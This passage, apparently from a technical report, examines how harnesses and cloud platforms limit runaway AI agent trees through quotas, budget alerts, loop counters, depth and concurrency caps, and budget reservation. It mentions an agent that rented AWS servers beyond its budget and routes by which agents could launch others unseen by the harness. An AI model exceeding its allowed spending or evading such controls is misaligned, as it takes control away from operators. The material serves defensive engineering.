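No process can start without the kernel, which gives it an advantage over a harness. An agent with command-line access may be able to start another agent as an ordinary program, which the harness would miss when counting subagents. Running the harness and its tools inside a control group would catch such a launch on the same machine, but it would not have caught the servers that the DN42 agent rented from Amazon.

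## How cloud platforms ration work and catch loops

AWS could have refused to rent servers to the DN42 agent, because renting one requires sending AWS a request. Cloud platforms check requests before granting them, as operating systems do with forks, because many users share the same machines. These checks work well for memory and processors, since each request states how much it needs, but less well for money, since a request's cost may not reach the billing system until hours later.

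### How Kubernetes admits a request

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. Its basic unit of work is the pod, which contains one or more running programs. Administrators usually give each team its own section of the cluster, called a namespace, and can set a quota on each namespace.

Every request to create something goes to a program called the API server. Kubernetes documents the order of its checks:

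1. The server establishes who sent the request and whether that sender has permission to make it.
2. Some admission plugins can change the request. For example, LimitRanger can add a default processor requirement to a pod that doesn't state one.
3. Other plugins, including ResourceQuota, check the final version of the request without changing it.
4. If no plugin objects, the server stores the new object and the cluster can act on it. One objection is enough to reject the whole request.

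ResourceQuota adds the new request to what the namespace has already claimed. If *U* is the total that the namespace's unfinished pods have requested, *r* is the new request and *Q* is the quota, the server accepts the pod only if

*U* + *r* ≤ *Q*

for every resource that the quota covers. Kubernetes' *Resource Quotas* gives the example of a team with 20 GiB of memory and 10 processor cores. Suppose its pods have already requested 17 GiB and 6 cores. A new pod that requests 4 GiB and one core fails with the error "403 Forbidden" and a message naming the limit it would have broken. A pod that requests 3 GiB succeeds.

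The sum uses the amounts pods request, whether or not they use them. A quota on memory or processors therefore works only if every pod specifies an amount, and the server may reject pods that don't. An agent launch has no such amount unless the harness supplies one, such as a maximum cost for each subagent.

Lowering the quota doesn't affect pods that are already running. If the administrator cuts the team's memory quota to 10 GiB, the running pods, which total 17 GiB, continue, but the team can't start another until enough of them finish.

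Kubernetes can also limit the number of objects in a namespace, and it offers two ways to count pods. The `pods` quota counts only unfinished pods, so a series of short-lived pods can continue indefinitely without reaching it, just as a chain of short-lived processes can avoid a cap on live processes. The `count/pods` quota also includes finished pods that haven't been deleted. The Kubernetes documentation recommends a similar quota on jobs to guard against a misconfigured CronJob, which creates jobs on a schedule. That quota also counts finished jobs, so a faulty schedule eventually reaches the limit unless something keeps deleting them.

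Some plugins rely on an outside program for decisions, and that program may be down when a request arrives. The Kubernetes plugin that checks the software images pods run has a setting for this, and the sample configuration allows every image if the checker fails. A harness that uses a separate budget service also needs a rule for outages. A small fixed allowance may be better than refusing every launch, which halts useful work, or allowing every launch, which removes the limit.

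A quota also can't stop someone who can edit it, so Kubernetes advises administrators to restrict who can change or delete quotas. The DN42 agent had full access to its AWS account, so it could probably have removed many of the limits set within that account.

### Admission without guaranteed capacity

Administrators can set Kubernetes quotas that add up to more than the cluster's capacity. Teams then compete for that capacity, which goes to whoever requests it first.

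Google deliberately oversold quota in Borg, its internal system for running programs on shared machines. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015) describes how the system worked after a decade of use. Each Borg job had a priority and consisted of one or more tasks running the same program. Users bought quota at a given priority for a period of months, for example 20 TiB of memory at production priority until the end of July. Borg checked the quota when a user submitted a job and immediately rejected any job that exceeded it.

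Google sold production quota only up to the capacity it had, so a production job within its quota would normally run. But many users bought more than they needed, in case their services grew. Google responded by overselling quota at lower priorities and giving every user infinite quota at priority zero.

At those lower priorities, a job could pass the quota check and then wait indefinitely for a machine. Borg also killed running tasks to make room for higher-priority ones, then put the killed tasks back in the queue. It did not let production tasks displace each other, because one displacement could set off a chain of others.

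Google's Borg cluster manager could promise users more memory than it had because killing a task freed that task's memory. Stopping an agent likewise frees its slot, so an operator can safely promise the same slots to several teams. Stopping an agent doesn't recover the money it has spent, so an operator who promises several teams the same dollars needs a separate cap on total spending.

Borg also checked the whole job, whereas Kubernetes checks each pod. Suppose a user wants ten copies of a program, each needing 2 GiB, and has 8 GiB of quota left. Borg would have rejected the job. A Kubernetes user would normally request the copies through a Deployment, an object that creates and manages pods. The server accepts the Deployment, but only four of its pods can start. The user has to check the Deployment's status to learn that the other six are missing.

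The same difference matters when a script launches 200 subagents. If the harness checks each launch separately and starts refusing after 50, the operator pays for 50 results that may be useless without the other 150. Checking the whole batch at once avoids this, but the script must be able to specify the number in advance.

### Cloud budgets and late billing data

The main cloud providers let customers set budgets, but most of these budgets only trigger alerts, which rely on billing data that can be many hours old.

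AWS updates its budget information up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, but its best-practices advice commits it only to updating the underlying billing data at least once a day. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, cost data typically takes 8 to 24 hours to arrive, according to Microsoft's *Tutorial* on budgets. Azure then compares the data with the budget every 24 hours. Reaching the budget doesn't stop anything by itself, but Azure normally sends an email within an hour of the comparison. If each step takes its longest typical time, the email arrives 49 hours after the spending.

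Google Cloud has a similar alerts-only budget. *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* recommends setting it below the money available, to allow for the delay in cost data. If a system spends *v* dollars an hour and a control takes effect *d* hours late, the budget has to be at least *v* × *d* dollars below the available money.

| Delay | Possible example | Extra spending at $10 an hour | Extra spending at $270 an hour |
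|---|---|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | A fast automatic cap | $0.83 | $22.50 |
| 12 hours | A long gap between AWS updates | $120 | $3,240 |
| 49 hours | The slowest typical Azure notice | $490 | $13,230 |

The $270 hourly rate is the DN42 agent's average. With a 12-hour delay, that agent could spend $3,240 before the first update, so no alert threshold would have kept it within the $1,000 available. The same delay would be tolerable for a system that spends $10 an hour. All three providers can also send alerts based on forecast costs, but a forecast can't account for a loop that began after the last update.

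Customers can attach actions to these notices. According to AWS's *Configuring budget actions*, a budget can apply a policy that denies permission to create new resources, or act on specific servers and databases. The action can run automatically or wait for a person to approve it. In the DN42 case, a policy against new servers would have left the existing ones running and incurring charges. The operator also couldn't have set up an action on those specific servers in advance, because the agent had not yet created them.

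Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets* gives an example of a customer with a monthly budget of $1,000. At 80% of the budget, Azure stops every virtual machine in a group labelled optional, and at 100% it stops all the virtual machines. Because the response covers whole groups, it could stop servers that an agent created after the operator set up the budget, but only after the cost data arrives.

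In July 2026, Google Cloud announced a public preview of a faster control, spend caps that block further use of AI services within minutes after spending reaches the limit (Nambi, 2026, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*). If the block took five minutes, an agent spending $50,000 an hour, about the rate of the one in the accounting ledger, would exceed the cap by about $4,200.

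The cap is faster because it uses estimated costs instead of final ones. The estimate uses list prices, so it can be too high for customers with discounts. With a 20% discount, a $1,000 cap would take effect at $800 of actual spending. The cap therefore refuses some work that is still within budget, but spending exceeds the limit by much less.

Each cap covers one service in one project. Google Cloud lists four eligible services. Two provide AI models and related tools, and two run customers' code on demand. The list doesn't include ordinary virtual machines, so a cap would not stop an agent from renting servers as the DN42 agent did.

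If an administrator lifts a spending cap during the month, it won't take effect again that month unless the administrator also raises the amount. Lifting a cap to restore an important service may therefore leave a runaway agent with no cap. Google Cloud also lifts every cap at the start of the next month, so an agent still retrying its requests can start spending again.

### Caps on model accounts

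Model providers can refuse requests themselves, so their account caps are more direct than most cloud budgets. OpenAI's spending alerts don't block requests, however, so a customer who wants a cap has to turn on "Enforce a hard limit" for the whole organisation or for one project. OpenAI also assigns each organisation a separate monthly usage limit.

A post in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier description of the monthly project budget as a "soft" threshold, meaning that requests continued after a project passed it. An operator who set such a budget should check whether it now blocks requests.

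Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists monthly spending caps for three standard tiers: $500 for Start, $1,000 for Build and $200,000 for Scale. Customers with custom arrangements have no monthly cap. A Scale customer could run up a bill as large as the accounting agent's $50,000, or the disputed $78,000 Codex run, without the cap blocking any requests.

Customers can set a lower limit for the organisation or for a workspace, which is a subdivision of the account. A limit on a separate workspace for experimental agents keeps a runaway tree of agents from using up the monthly limit that other teams depend on. But a spending limit on the default workspace may not cover some usage that the organisation's limit does, including sessions on Claude Managed Agents (Anthropic's hosted agent service) and some use of Claude Code.

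Anthropic returns error 429 both when a request exceeds a tier's monthly cap and when a customer sends requests too quickly. Waiting a few seconds often resolves the error if requests were too fast, but the monthly cap lasts until the first of the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. A harness that retries every 429 could therefore keep an agent waiting for weeks. Anthropic includes a more detailed code in the response so that software can tell the two cases apart.

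Anthropic also limits the number of requests and tokens per minute. Its support pages say it checks every request against the limits of both the workspace and the organisation, much as the Linux kernel checks a fork against every group above the process. These rate limits don't correspond directly to spending. Cached tokens, which the provider has stored from an earlier request, don't count towards the standard input limit, but customers still pay a reduced price for them. If 80% of input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million input tokens in total. An agent that repeatedly rereads the same long conversation could therefore stay under the limit while running up a bill.

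Another control, the ramp limit, restricts how quickly usage can grow. Anthropic lets an organisation exceed its recent peak by a fixed step each minute, until it reaches its ordinary rate limit. If the starting amount and the step are both 100,000 tokens a minute, the limit after ten minutes is at most 1.1 million. A tree of agents that started at 100,000 tokens a minute and doubled its usage every minute would by then need about 102 million, so most of its requests would fail.

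The ramp limit is useful against a sudden burst of launches because it can act before cost data arrives and without information about the shape of the tree. It can also interrupt legitimate work that starts all at once, and Anthropic advises customers to begin large jobs slowly. It doesn't affect a single agent that repeats itself at a steady pace.

### A loop counter that travels with the request

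AWS Lambda has a control designed specifically for loops. Lambda runs a customer's code, called a function, whenever a particular event occurs, such as a message arriving in a queue. If the function writes its output to the same queue by mistake, the new message starts the function again. This loop can continue indefinitely and use all the capacity the account has for running functions.

Lambda detects recursive loops by counting how many times an event has started a function, according to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*. A supported AWS service attaches tracing data, which includes the count, to the event it sends to Lambda. AWS's programming library updates that data when the function sends the event on to another supported service. AWS Community's *Detect recursive loop and stop run-away AWS Lambda function* (2024) identifies the field as "Lineage",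 in a header that travels with the request. After about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next.

This control falls between admission control and runtime monitoring. Lambda blocks a run before it starts, so the blocked run costs nothing. But it detects the loop only after about 16 runs, which the customer has already paid for. For a short piece of code, those runs usually cost very little. If each were an agent session costing $1.83, like the software-market overview in Anthropic's budget example, they would cost about $29.

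Lambda also counts calls without determining whether they are doing useful work. A function might correctly process 50 pages of results by calling itself once per page, and Lambda would stop it after about 16. The documented setting lets the developer turn off loop detection for that function, but not raise the limit. Turning it off also stops the measurement of blocked runs, which could have warned the developer of a problem.

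The count travels with each message, so it seems to measure the length of a chain rather than the total number of runs. Suppose every run sends two messages and each starts another run. AWS describes no counter shared between branches, so each branch would presumably reach 16 separately. Lambda would eventually block every branch, but the function could run 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 32,768 = 65,535 times first.

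Blocking a run doesn't remove the message that caused it. If the message came from Amazon SQS, AWS's queue service, Lambda keeps retrying it and blocking the run until the message reaches the queue's retry limit. The message then moves to a separate queue for failed messages, if the customer has set one up. AWS records the blocked run in its monitoring data immediately, but the email notification can take up to 3.5 hours. A late notification matters less here than a late budget alert because the chain has already stopped, though the work in the message remains unfinished.

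AWS has expanded the kinds of loops that Lambda can detect. The first version, which AWS (2023) announced in July 2023, covered SQS and the notification service SNS. AWS (2024) added the file storage service S3 in October 2024, which let Lambda catch a function that kept processing its own output files. AWS (2026) extended detection to all its commercial regions in August 2026. Detection now also covers loops that involve only Lambda functions and loops that pass through custom event buses in EventBridge, a service that routes events between programs.

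A loop that passes through an unsupported service can still go undetected. AWS gives its database service DynamoDB as an example. If a function writes a record to a DynamoDB table and that change starts the function again, Lambda can't detect the loop. Detection also fails if the function uses a version of AWS's programming library that is too old to update the count.

Even with full support, the count covers only repeated runs of a function. An agent could call a model hundreds of times in a single run without increasing the count, so Lambda would miss a retry loop like the accounting agent's if the whole loop happened within one run. For loops that Lambda can't detect, AWS recommends alarms on sudden increases in the number of runs or in how many happen at once. Those alarms would catch a function that keeps restarting through DynamoDB, but not an agent looping inside one run, which needs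 a limit on its model calls.

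## Setting limits on depth, fan-out and concurrency

A depth cap on agents limits how long a chain of launches can get but not how many chains there are, a weakness it shares with AWS Lambda's loop counter. Harnesses therefore usually pair the cap with a limit on fan-out (the number of subagents one agent launches) or on concurrency.

### The largest tree the limits allow

Suppose each agent can launch at most *b* subagents and the tree can extend *d* levels below the root. The root then has at most

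*b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ

descendants. A fan-out of 5 and a depth of 5 allow 3,905. A fan-out of 20 and a depth of 3 allow 8,420, of which 8,000 are in the bottom level. Lowering the depth cap from 3 to 2 would leave only 420, while halving the fan-out to 10 would leave 1,110.

A concurrency limit doesn't cap either figure over time. If *C* agents can run at once and each takes *T* hours, the tree can launch *C* / *T* agents an hour. With 20 slots and agents that finish in five minutes, it can launch 240 an hour, so it could run all 8,420 in about 35 hours.

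The concurrency limit controls how fast a run can spend money. If each agent costs 10 cents a minute, a limit of 20 caps spending at $2 a minute, however many agents the run launches in total. Anyone watching the run has more time to react, but an unattended run can still grow as large as the other limits allow.

### The size of a typical tree

Most agents launch fewer subagents than they could, so the worst case is a poor guide to an ordinary run. A branching process is a simple mathematical model of the ordinary case. Each agent launches a random number of subagents, independently of the others, with an average of *m*. The first level then has *m* agents on average, the second has *m*², and so on. If *m* is below 1, the expected size of the whole tree, including the root, is

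1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 / (1 − *m*).

If *m* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and only a cap keeps the average down.

| Average launches per agent | Expected agents, no depth cap | Depth cap of 3 | Depth cap of 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 1.2 | Unlimited | 5.4 | 9.9 |
| 3 | Unlimited | 40 | 364 |

Tree sizes vary widely around these averages. If the number of launches per agent follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, then at an average of 0.95 about 39% of trees consist of the root alone, while a few contain hundreds of agents. The standard deviation is about 87 agents, more than four times the mean.

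Above an average of 1, some trees never stop without help. Let *q* be the probability that a tree dies out. It dies out only if the subtree below each of the root's children does, which for a Poisson average of 1.2 gives

*q* = e^(1.2(*q* − 1)).

The solution below 1 is about 0.69, so 31% of trees grow forever. The other 69% end on their own, which makes the fault easy to miss in testing. A developer who ran this setup five times would have about a 15% chance of seeing every run finish normally.

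Tree size also depends heavily on how readily a model delegates. Raising *m* from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the average size of an uncapped tree. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 delegates more readily than earlier models. Claude Code's standard prompt includes an instruction for Opus 5 not to launch subagents unless asked, but an application with its own prompt doesn't get that instruction. An operator who switches models should therefore remeasure the number of launches, even if no limit has changed.

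In real trees, unlike in the model, subagents usually receive smaller tasks than their parents, so they have less to delegate and *m* falls with depth. The exception is the endless chain that *LCM* describes, in which every agent launches exactly one other and the task never shrinks.

### What the products enforce

The main coding agents have quite different defaults, and all of them changed during 2026.

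| Product and date of documentation | Maximum depth | Subagents per agent | Running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, June 2026 | 1 | No limit listed | 6 open threads |
| Codex, September 2026 | No setting listed | No limit listed | Codex chooses the default |
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 active at a time | 8 for each launching agent |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | No separate limit | 20 per session |

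None of these products has a documented default cap on total launches, and Anthropic states that Claude Code has none. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents runs on Claude Code and accepts the same depth and concurrency settings.

On June 10, Claude Code began letting subagents launch their own subagents, up to five levels deep (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic described the cap as a way to prevent runaway concurrent trees. But Claude Code did not yet limit how many subagents could run at once, so a tree within the five-level cap could still grow very large.

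Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) described the cap as applying to chains of background subagents, which run while their parents continue. Foreground subagents, which make their parents wait, could form chains of any length until a fix about a week later, according to Matins (2026), a news brief that covers Claude Code releases. In a foreground chain, every agent except the newest is waiting, so a runaway chain might look like a single slow task.

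On July 17, Anthropic capped each session at 200 subagent launches to stop runaway delegation loops. On July 21, it limited a session to 20 subagents running at once and turned off nesting by default. On July 24, it turned nesting back on, with a depth limit of 3.

Anthropic removed the cap of 200 on August 7, after only three weeks, explaining that long-running sessions would no longer refuse new subagents (Anthropic, 2026). Removing the cap was a real loss because none of the other limits restricted the total size of a tree.

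The trouble seems to have been that the cap counted subagents across a whole session. A session can last for days and include many unrelated requests. If each request used five subagents, the user would reach the cap after 40 requests, even though every tree was small. Clearing the conversation reset the count, but the user then had to continue without that context. A separate cap for each request would have caused fewer false refusals and still stopped a loop.

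The remaining limits, on depth and concurrency, might not have stopped a run like the reported Codex one with 826 child tasks. The old session cap would have stopped it at 200 tasks, which would have cost about $19,000 at the estimated average. That is a quarter of the reported total but still far too much for an interface check, so a sensible cap for that job would have been much lower.

In February, OpenClaw (2026) set the default depth limit to 1, with a comment in the code that subagents should not launch others unless the operator opted in. By September, the default was 5, the highest value its settings allow.

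Codex has become harder to assess from its settings. In June, OpenAI advised users to keep the depth at 1 unless they needed recursive delegation. By September, OpenAI's list of settings no longer included depth. Codex may still have a depth limit, but an operator can't find or change one from that list. Codex can also now launch subagents because a project's instruction file calls for them, so the person making a request may not expect any.

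Operators should set these values themselves because the defaults change so often. In July, a team that relied on Claude Code's default depth went from no nesting to three levels within three days by installing an update. Tech Dev Notes, which publishes release summaries, advises people who depend on parallel or nested subagents to set both limits explicitly.

### Removing the tool or returning an error

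A harness can enforce a depth limit by removing the launch tool from agents at the last level. Claude Code and OpenClaw both do this for ordinary subagents. OpenAI's *Add configurable agent spawn depth*, a change to the Codex source code, switches off the multi-agent feature once an agent reaches the configured depth.

The alternative is to leave the tool in place and return an error. In an earlier change to the Codex source, OpenAI had the harness calculate a proposed child's depth before creating the child. If the depth exceeded the limit, the harness sent the model a message stating the limit.

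Removing the tool uses fewer tokens, because the model doesn't write a launch request that can't succeed. Returning an error lets the agent see why it has to change its plan, but it takes a model call and the message stays in the agent's context.

Claude Code makes an exception for forks, which are subagents that start with a copy of their parent's conversation. A fork at the depth limit keeps the launch tool, but calling it returns an error. Claude Code probably keeps the tool to preserve caching. A fork has the same instructions and tool definitions as its parent, so its first request can reuse the provider's stored copy of the parent's prompt. Removing the tool would change the prompt, and the provider would have to process the conversation again at full price.

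Removal also works poorly for a concurrency limit, because the number of running agents keeps changing. Claude Code instead returns an error when all 20 slots are full.

Whichever method the harness uses, it has to cover every way of starting an agent. The foreground chains were one omission, and Claude Code still documents several exceptions to its concurrency limit:

- Resuming a finished subagent takes a slot without checking the limit. If 20 subagents are running and Claude resumes ten others, 30 will be running.
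- A fork that the user starts by command also takes a slot, but the limit never blocks it.
- Agents in workflows and agent teams follow separate limits.
- The limit does not apply in sessions that use a setting called ultracode.

The first exception resembles Linux letting an administrator move an existing process into a full group. It may be reasonable for the same reason, since someone has already admitted the agent once. But a finished agent uses no resources until it is resumed, so a strict limit would count resuming it as a launch.

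Workflows matter more because one script can run hundreds of agents. Since July 24, Claude Code's default guideline has been fewer than 15 agents per workflow, but Anthropic describes it as advisory. Claude Code removes the workflow tool from all subagents, so they can't start new workflows further down the tree.

Agents may also be able to bypass the limits through the command line. Anthropic's November release notes describe a setting for self-hosted machines that makes Claude Code commands run inside an existing session share that session's identity. Without that setting, the inner run presumably starts its own count. Operators who need a firm limit should test this route as well as the launch tool.

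### Counting per parent or across the tree

OpenClaw's limits apply separately to each launching agent. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, one agent can have five active children, and any agents those children launch don't count toward the root agent's limit. With the default depth of 5, the root could have 3,905 active descendants without any agent exceeding its own limit. At a depth of 2, it could have 30.

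The total number of agents launched can exceed even 3,905, because an agent can launch another child when one finishes. The formula at the start of this section applies only if there is a limit on how many children an agent ever launches, and OpenClaw limits only how many are active at once.

An earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation described the limit of eight concurrent runs as global, which would mean that adding agents or levels could not raise the total above eight. Under the newer rule, each additional coordinator gets its own eight slots, although the limit of five active children normally applies first.

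Global limits can deadlock the whole tree if the harness makes new agents wait for a slot. Suppose eight coordinators fill all eight slots, and each launches a child and waits for its report. The children can't start until a coordinator finishes, and no coordinator can finish without its child's report. The harness can avoid this by refusing the launches, as Claude Code does, or by not counting coordinators that are only waiting toward the limit.

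A shared limit can also be unfair, since one branch in Claude Code could take all 20 slots. Counting each launch against limits at more than one level, as Linux does with nested groups, would be fairer. For example, a limit of 5 active children per agent and 20 in the tree would stop one parent from taking all the slots, and the total could not exceed 20 however deep the tree grew.

OpenClaw applies the current depth setting to existing sessions, a feature that would be useful in other systems. Lowering the cap takes the launch tools away from agents that are already too deep, so an operator who sees a tree growing can stop it from getting deeper without losing the work in progress.

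### What happens after a refusal

A Claude Code subagent at the depth limit does its delegated work itself and returns one summary. The operator usually wants this, but it isn't necessarily cheaper.

An operator can't assume that each refused launch saves the cost of an agent, because the subagent that asked for the launch may do the work itself. Suppose it has to read eight files of 20,000 tokens each. If it gives one file to each of eight children, they read 160,000 tokens. If it reads the files itself in eight successive calls, each call also includes all the earlier files, so the calls process 20,000 + 40,000 + … + 160,000 = 720,000 tokens. Caching makes the repeated tokens much cheaper, and every child has its own startup instructions, so the difference in cost may be small or even reversed.

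At the concurrency limit, Claude Code's error message tells Claude not to retry, although a launch would succeed once a slot became free. This prevents a loop of failed requests but can leave work undone. Suppose three reviewers each find eight possible bugs and try to launch a separate agent to verify each one, so the review needs 27 subagents. If the limit is 20 and the reviewers keep their slots while they wait, 17 verifiers start and the other seven fail to launch.

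The reviewers may check the remaining seven bugs themselves, or they may return a mix of verified and unverified findings. The root sees only their final reports, so it may not notice that some findings are unverified. A prompt that tells each reviewer to list any work it could not delegate would reduce this risk. The harness could also queue the seven requests. If each verification took five minutes, the verifications would then take about ten minutes in total instead of five.

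Codex's tool for processing a data file keeps better track of missing results. It runs one worker per row and lets the user set how many run at once. If a worker never delivers a result, its row in the exported file shows an error, so the user can see which rows to run again.

### When more agents are worth having

The harm done by refusing a launch depends on whether the extra agents would have improved the result. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, December 2025) offers some of the best evidence. The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 180 configurations, using standard tools and token budgets. Because the budget was fixed, a larger team couldn't do better just by using more tokens.

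The results varied greatly with the task. On financial analysis, where agents could work on different parts independently, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.9% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the previous ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. Refusing to launch more agents would therefore have hurt performance on financial analysis and probably improved it on planning.

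Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so a single agent may now exceed that threshold on many jobs that once benefited from a team. But the threshold may be different for newer models, which could also be better at coordinating.

The way agents were connected also affected how much they amplified errors. Agents working independently, without checking each other's results, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. The coordinated team is the closest match to a parent with subagents. This supports having a parent check the results it receives, but more children give it more to check.

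Kim and colleagues did not test trees in which subagents launch their own subagents, so their results can't show whether a depth of 3 is better than 1. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* supports nesting and ties the number of children to the number of items. That is a sensible way to choose fan-out for independent work, but it doesn't show that a third or fourth level is useful.

Adding a second level of agents can reduce how much the root has to read. Anthropic warns that detailed reports from many subagents can use up much of the parent's context. If 100 subagents each return 2,000 tokens, the root has to read 200,000 tokens, and Willison notes that performance often falls beyond about that point. If ten coordinators each summarise ten of those reports in 2,000 tokens, each coordinator reads 20,000 tokens, and so does the root. This adds ten agents and another round of summarising, which may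 lose details.

On the same assumptions, a third level becomes useful at around 1,000 pieces of work and a fifth at around 100,000. Some tasks also have natural levels. Anthropic gives the example of a reviewer that launches a verifier for each finding, which needs a depth of 2 even with few findings. A default of 1 would be too strict for that job, but an ordinary request seems unlikely to need OpenClaw's 5.

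The right limit on fan-out depends more on the kind of work. OpenAI recommends starting with parallel agents for reading tasks, such as exploration, testing and summarising, and being more careful when several agents edit code at once, because their changes can conflict. An operator could reasonably allow 20 agents that only read but just two or three that edit code.

### Requiring each delegation to narrow the task

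A depth cap of three can block a useful fourth level of work while allowing three levels of agents that only pass the same task along. *LCM* drops the cap and instead requires each nested delegation to narrow the task, which would stop such a chain at its first nested launch. On July 7, Anthropic made a similar change to Claude Code by making subagents less likely to delegate their entire task again, but it did not enforce this as a rule.

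In mathematics, a process must stop if each step reduces a quantity that can't shrink forever. The rule makes a tree end because the number of files is such a quantity. An agent with 100 files can hand over at most 99, its child at most 98, and so on, until one agent has a single file and can't delegate any.

Requiring each child's task to be narrower than its parent's doesn't guarantee that delegation will end when tasks are described in words. An agent researching the causes of a war could delegate the economic causes to a child, which could delegate the price of grain. Later agents could narrow that to the price in one town, then in one year, then according to one merchant, with no obvious final task. A real model would probably stop at some point, but the rule wouldn't force it to.

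The harness also needs a way to check whether a task is narrower. It could ask the agent to state what it is handing over and what it is keeping, and refuse the launch if the agent is keeping nothing. But an agent could keep only the job of passing on the result, and the chain would continue. A second model could judge the two statements, but this would add a model call to every launch.

An imperfect judge would work well against a single chain. If it catches nine out of ten launches that hand over the whole task, each faulty agent successfully launches 0.1 others on average instead of 1, and the chain soon ends. But if each faulty agent tries to launch 20 copies, two get through on average, and the tree can keep growing. The judge would probably also repeat its mistakes, because children that receive nearly the same prompt are likely to describe their work in nearly the same words.

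Requiring every child's task to be strictly smaller than its parent's doesn't keep the tree small, even if the rule is perfectly enforced. Suppose an agent has ten files and launches ten children, each responsible for a different set of nine. Each child launches nine more with eight files each, and so on down to agents with one file. The depth never exceeds 9, but the complete tree has 6,235,301 agents because the children's tasks overlap.

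A stricter version of the rule prevents this. Each agent must keep at least one item for itself, and no two of its children may receive the same item. Every agent in the tree then has at least one item that belongs to no other agent, so a job with 100 files can never have more than 100 agents. A harness can check the rule by comparing lists, without judging any prose. The tree could still be a slow chain of 100 agents, each keeping one file.

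Many tasks don't come as a list, however. For those, a number that the harness controls can replace the item count. The fuel in *L3M* works this way, as long as every launch uses at least one unit, because children can only draw on what their parent has left.

The narrowing rule also causes false refusals. A subagent may discover that its whole task needs a database tool that only a specialist agent has. It should then hand over the whole task, but the rule would block this. An exception for specialists would solve the problem, but two specialists could then pass the same task back and forth forever.

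For these reasons, the narrowing rule works better as an addition to numerical limits than as a replacement. It can block a pointless launch before the tree reaches any cap. If the wording of a task gets past the check, a limit on total launches per request, set somewhat above what the job normally needs, would still stop both the endless chain and the overlapping tree.

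## Reserving a budget before each launch

A cap on total launches limits how many agents a request can create, but not what they cost. One agent may cost a few cents and another several dollars. A spending limit addresses cost directly. Checking the money spent so far before each model call works for a single agent, but it can fail on every run when several subagents share the limit.

### Three subagents and a cap of 60

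Khan reproduced the race condition behind the catalogue's delegation overruns in a small experiment. Three subagents shared a spending cap of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Before calling the model, the code for each subagent checked that the shared total plus the call's estimated cost, 31 units, would fit under the cap. After the reply arrived, it added the actual cost, 23 units, to the total. But all three checks ran before the first reply came back, so each one read a total of zero and passed, and the three calls cost 69 units.

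This race can easily occur because the gap between the check and the update lasts as long as the model takes to answer, often several seconds. Any sibling that checks during the gap reads an out-of-date total.

Khan ran this version and four others 30 times each:

| Version | Cap | Subagents admitted | Average spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shared total, no lock (Python) | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
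| Shared total, lock and reservation (Python) | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Cap split three ways (Rust) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Cap split three ways (Rust) | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Shared total, lock and reservation (Rust) | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

With a lock, only one subagent at a time can check the total and reserve its 31 units. The first succeeds, but a second reservation would bring the total to 62, over the cap of 60, so the code refuses the other two. Splitting the cap among the three subagents removes the shared total. With a cap of 60, each gets 20 units, which is too little for one call. With a cap of 100, each gets 33 and all three run.

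Khan set the model's temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from its output, so the 30 runs of each version were nearly identical. The experiment demonstrates a mechanism, but 30 runs show little more than one would. In a separate test of the reservation method, Khan ran 160 sessions at four temperatures and found no overruns and no false refusals.

The last row of the table is weak evidence that the lock prevents overspending. That version had a much shorter prompt, so each call used about one unit, and three calls could not have passed 60 even without a lock. The row does show that the lock admitted one subagent and refused two.

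When Khan also varied the cap, the unlocked version exceeded caps of 50 and 60 but not 69 or 100, because the three calls together used 69. If a team tests only with caps high enough to cover all the calls, the limit will seem to work and the team will miss the fault.

The split versions use Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Khan's budget is a value that code can't copy, and splitting it uses up the original. Three Rust translations of the faulty Python code didn't compile. The compiler's check protects against a forgotten lock, but only in Rust, and most of the catalogued incidents involved Python projects. A correct lock kept spending within the cap in either language.

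### Reserve, run, settle

The locked version follows a general procedure:

1. Work out the most the call could cost, from the length of the prompt, the limit on output and the provider's prices.
2. In one indivisible step, check that this amount fits in the budget and reserve it.
3. Make the call.
4. Settle the reservation by replacing it with the actual cost, which returns the rest to the budget.

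Let *B* be the budget, *S* the settled spending, *R* the total of all open reservations and *r* the new reservation. The harness admits the call only if

*S* + *R* + *r* ≤ *B*

and adds *r* to *R* before any other check can run. If the call then costs *a*, settlement subtracts *r* from *R* and adds *a* to *S*. As long as *a* is never more than *r*, settlement can't increase *S* + *R*, so the total stays within *B* however many agents run at once. The condition that *a* ≤ *r* is the hard part in practice.

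The lock has to cover the bookkeeping in steps 2 and 4 but not the call. Holding it during the call would force the subagents to run one at a time.

Khan's locked version refused two subagents, although a second call would have fitted, since two calls use only 46 units. Making the subagents wait would have let the second one run. After the first call settled at 23, a second reservation of 31 would have brought the total to 54, within the cap. After the second call settled, a third reservation would have brought the total to 77, over the cap. The cap therefore has to be 93 to run all three subagents at once, or 77 to run them in turn, although the work uses only 69.

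A launch is harder to price than a call, because nobody knows how many calls the new agent will make. The harness can instead give the child an allowance and reserve that amount from the parent's budget. A child with $2 can't spend more than that, because each of its calls has to pass the same check against its allowance. If it finishes after spending $1.30, the parent gets 70 cents back.

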